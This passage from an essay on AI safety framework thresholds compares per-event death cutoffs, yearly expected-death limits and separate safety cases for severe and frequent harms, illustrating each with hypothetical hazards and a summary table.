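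If the cutoff were that low, the framework would cover almost anything that could kill someone, including a recipe that doesn't disclose that it contains nuts. A company could not promise that a product with 100 million users would never contribute to a death, so it would also need to say how much risk is acceptable. It would need new tests too, since capability tests don't detect bad advice. The advantage of a lower cutoff is that it would cover mid-sized harms, such as an attack that killed 60 people.

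Another remedy is to keep the single-event limit and add a yearly limit. Suppose a framework covers any hazard that could kill 1,000 people at once or that causes at least 100 expected deaths a year. A qualifies under the single-event limit, B under the yearly limit with its 200 deaths a year, and C under both. The yearly limit alone would exclude A, which has only 5 expected deaths a year.

Anyone who sets a limit on deaths has to decide which deaths to add together. If the limit is 100 deaths per flaw, a company can have four flaws that each kill 50 people and stay below it, although 200 people die. If the limit applies to each update of a model, twenty updates that each add 10 deaths a year would all be allowed, which is Vredenburgh's problem again. A limit for the whole company would cover both cases, but it would also penalize a careful company for having more users than a careless one.

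A yearly count is also subject to chance. If a chatbot's flaw causes an average of 90 deaths a year and the deaths are independent, the count will exceed 100 in about one year in seven. If the average is 110, the count will be 100 or lower in nearly one year in five. A count above 100 would therefore be a poor basis for automatically banning a product, but a good enough reason to start an investigation.

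A yearly total also requires estimating risk, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that risk is hard to estimate reliably. That objection is strong for A and C but weaker for B, because the company can count B's deaths after release.

The third remedy is to write separate safety cases for severe and frequent harms. The severe case would cover A and C, and the developer would argue before release that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards are strong enough. The frequent case would cover B. The developer might argue that deaths are below one per million users a year and as low as reasonably practicable, using tests for bad advice before release and incident reports afterwards. B's actual rate is two per million, so this argument would fail until the company lowered the rate.

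| Rule | A: 5,000 deaths, once in 1,000 years | B: 200 single deaths a year | C: a million deaths, once in 100 years | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 50 deaths per event | Covered | Left out | Covered | More scenarios to assess, but B still missing |
| Cutoff of one death per event | Covered | Covered | Covered | Almost every lethal hazard comes in |
| 1,000 deaths per event, or 100 expected a year | Covered | Covered | Covered | Someone must decide which deaths to add together |
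| Separate safety cases | Severe case | Frequent case | Severe case | More work, and hazards that affect both cases |

Separate safety cases would let each team use evidence suited to the harms it covers. The developer could update the case covering frequent harms every month without repeating months of work on the biological weapons case. Bloomfield and Rushby see potential benefit in a set of linked cases, though they do not propose this division.

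Feakins and colleagues criticise plans to split safety cases by stage of development because decisions at one stage affect the others, and the same objection applies to splitting them by severity. A filter that blocks every question about toxic gases would strengthen the safety case for severe harms, but it might also stop the chatbot from warning someone not to mix bleach with another cleaning product. Both teams would need to work from one list of hazards, and someone would have to be responsible for how each team's safeguards affect the other's work.

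A safety case for frequent harms could also become a formality. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision someone has already made. If only the safety case for severe harms could delay a release, a company might write the one for frequent harms after choosing the launch date. To prevent this, the safety case for frequent harms would also have to be able to stop a launch, at least when the developer already knew of a serious fault.

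A company could limit the extra work by combining the last two remedies. It would log every hazard but write a full safety case for a frequent harm only after linking, say, 100 deaths in a year to one flaw. Hazard B would reach that number in about six months. The images people made with Grok would never reach it, so someone would also have to choose a numerical limit for serious violations of privacy and dignity.
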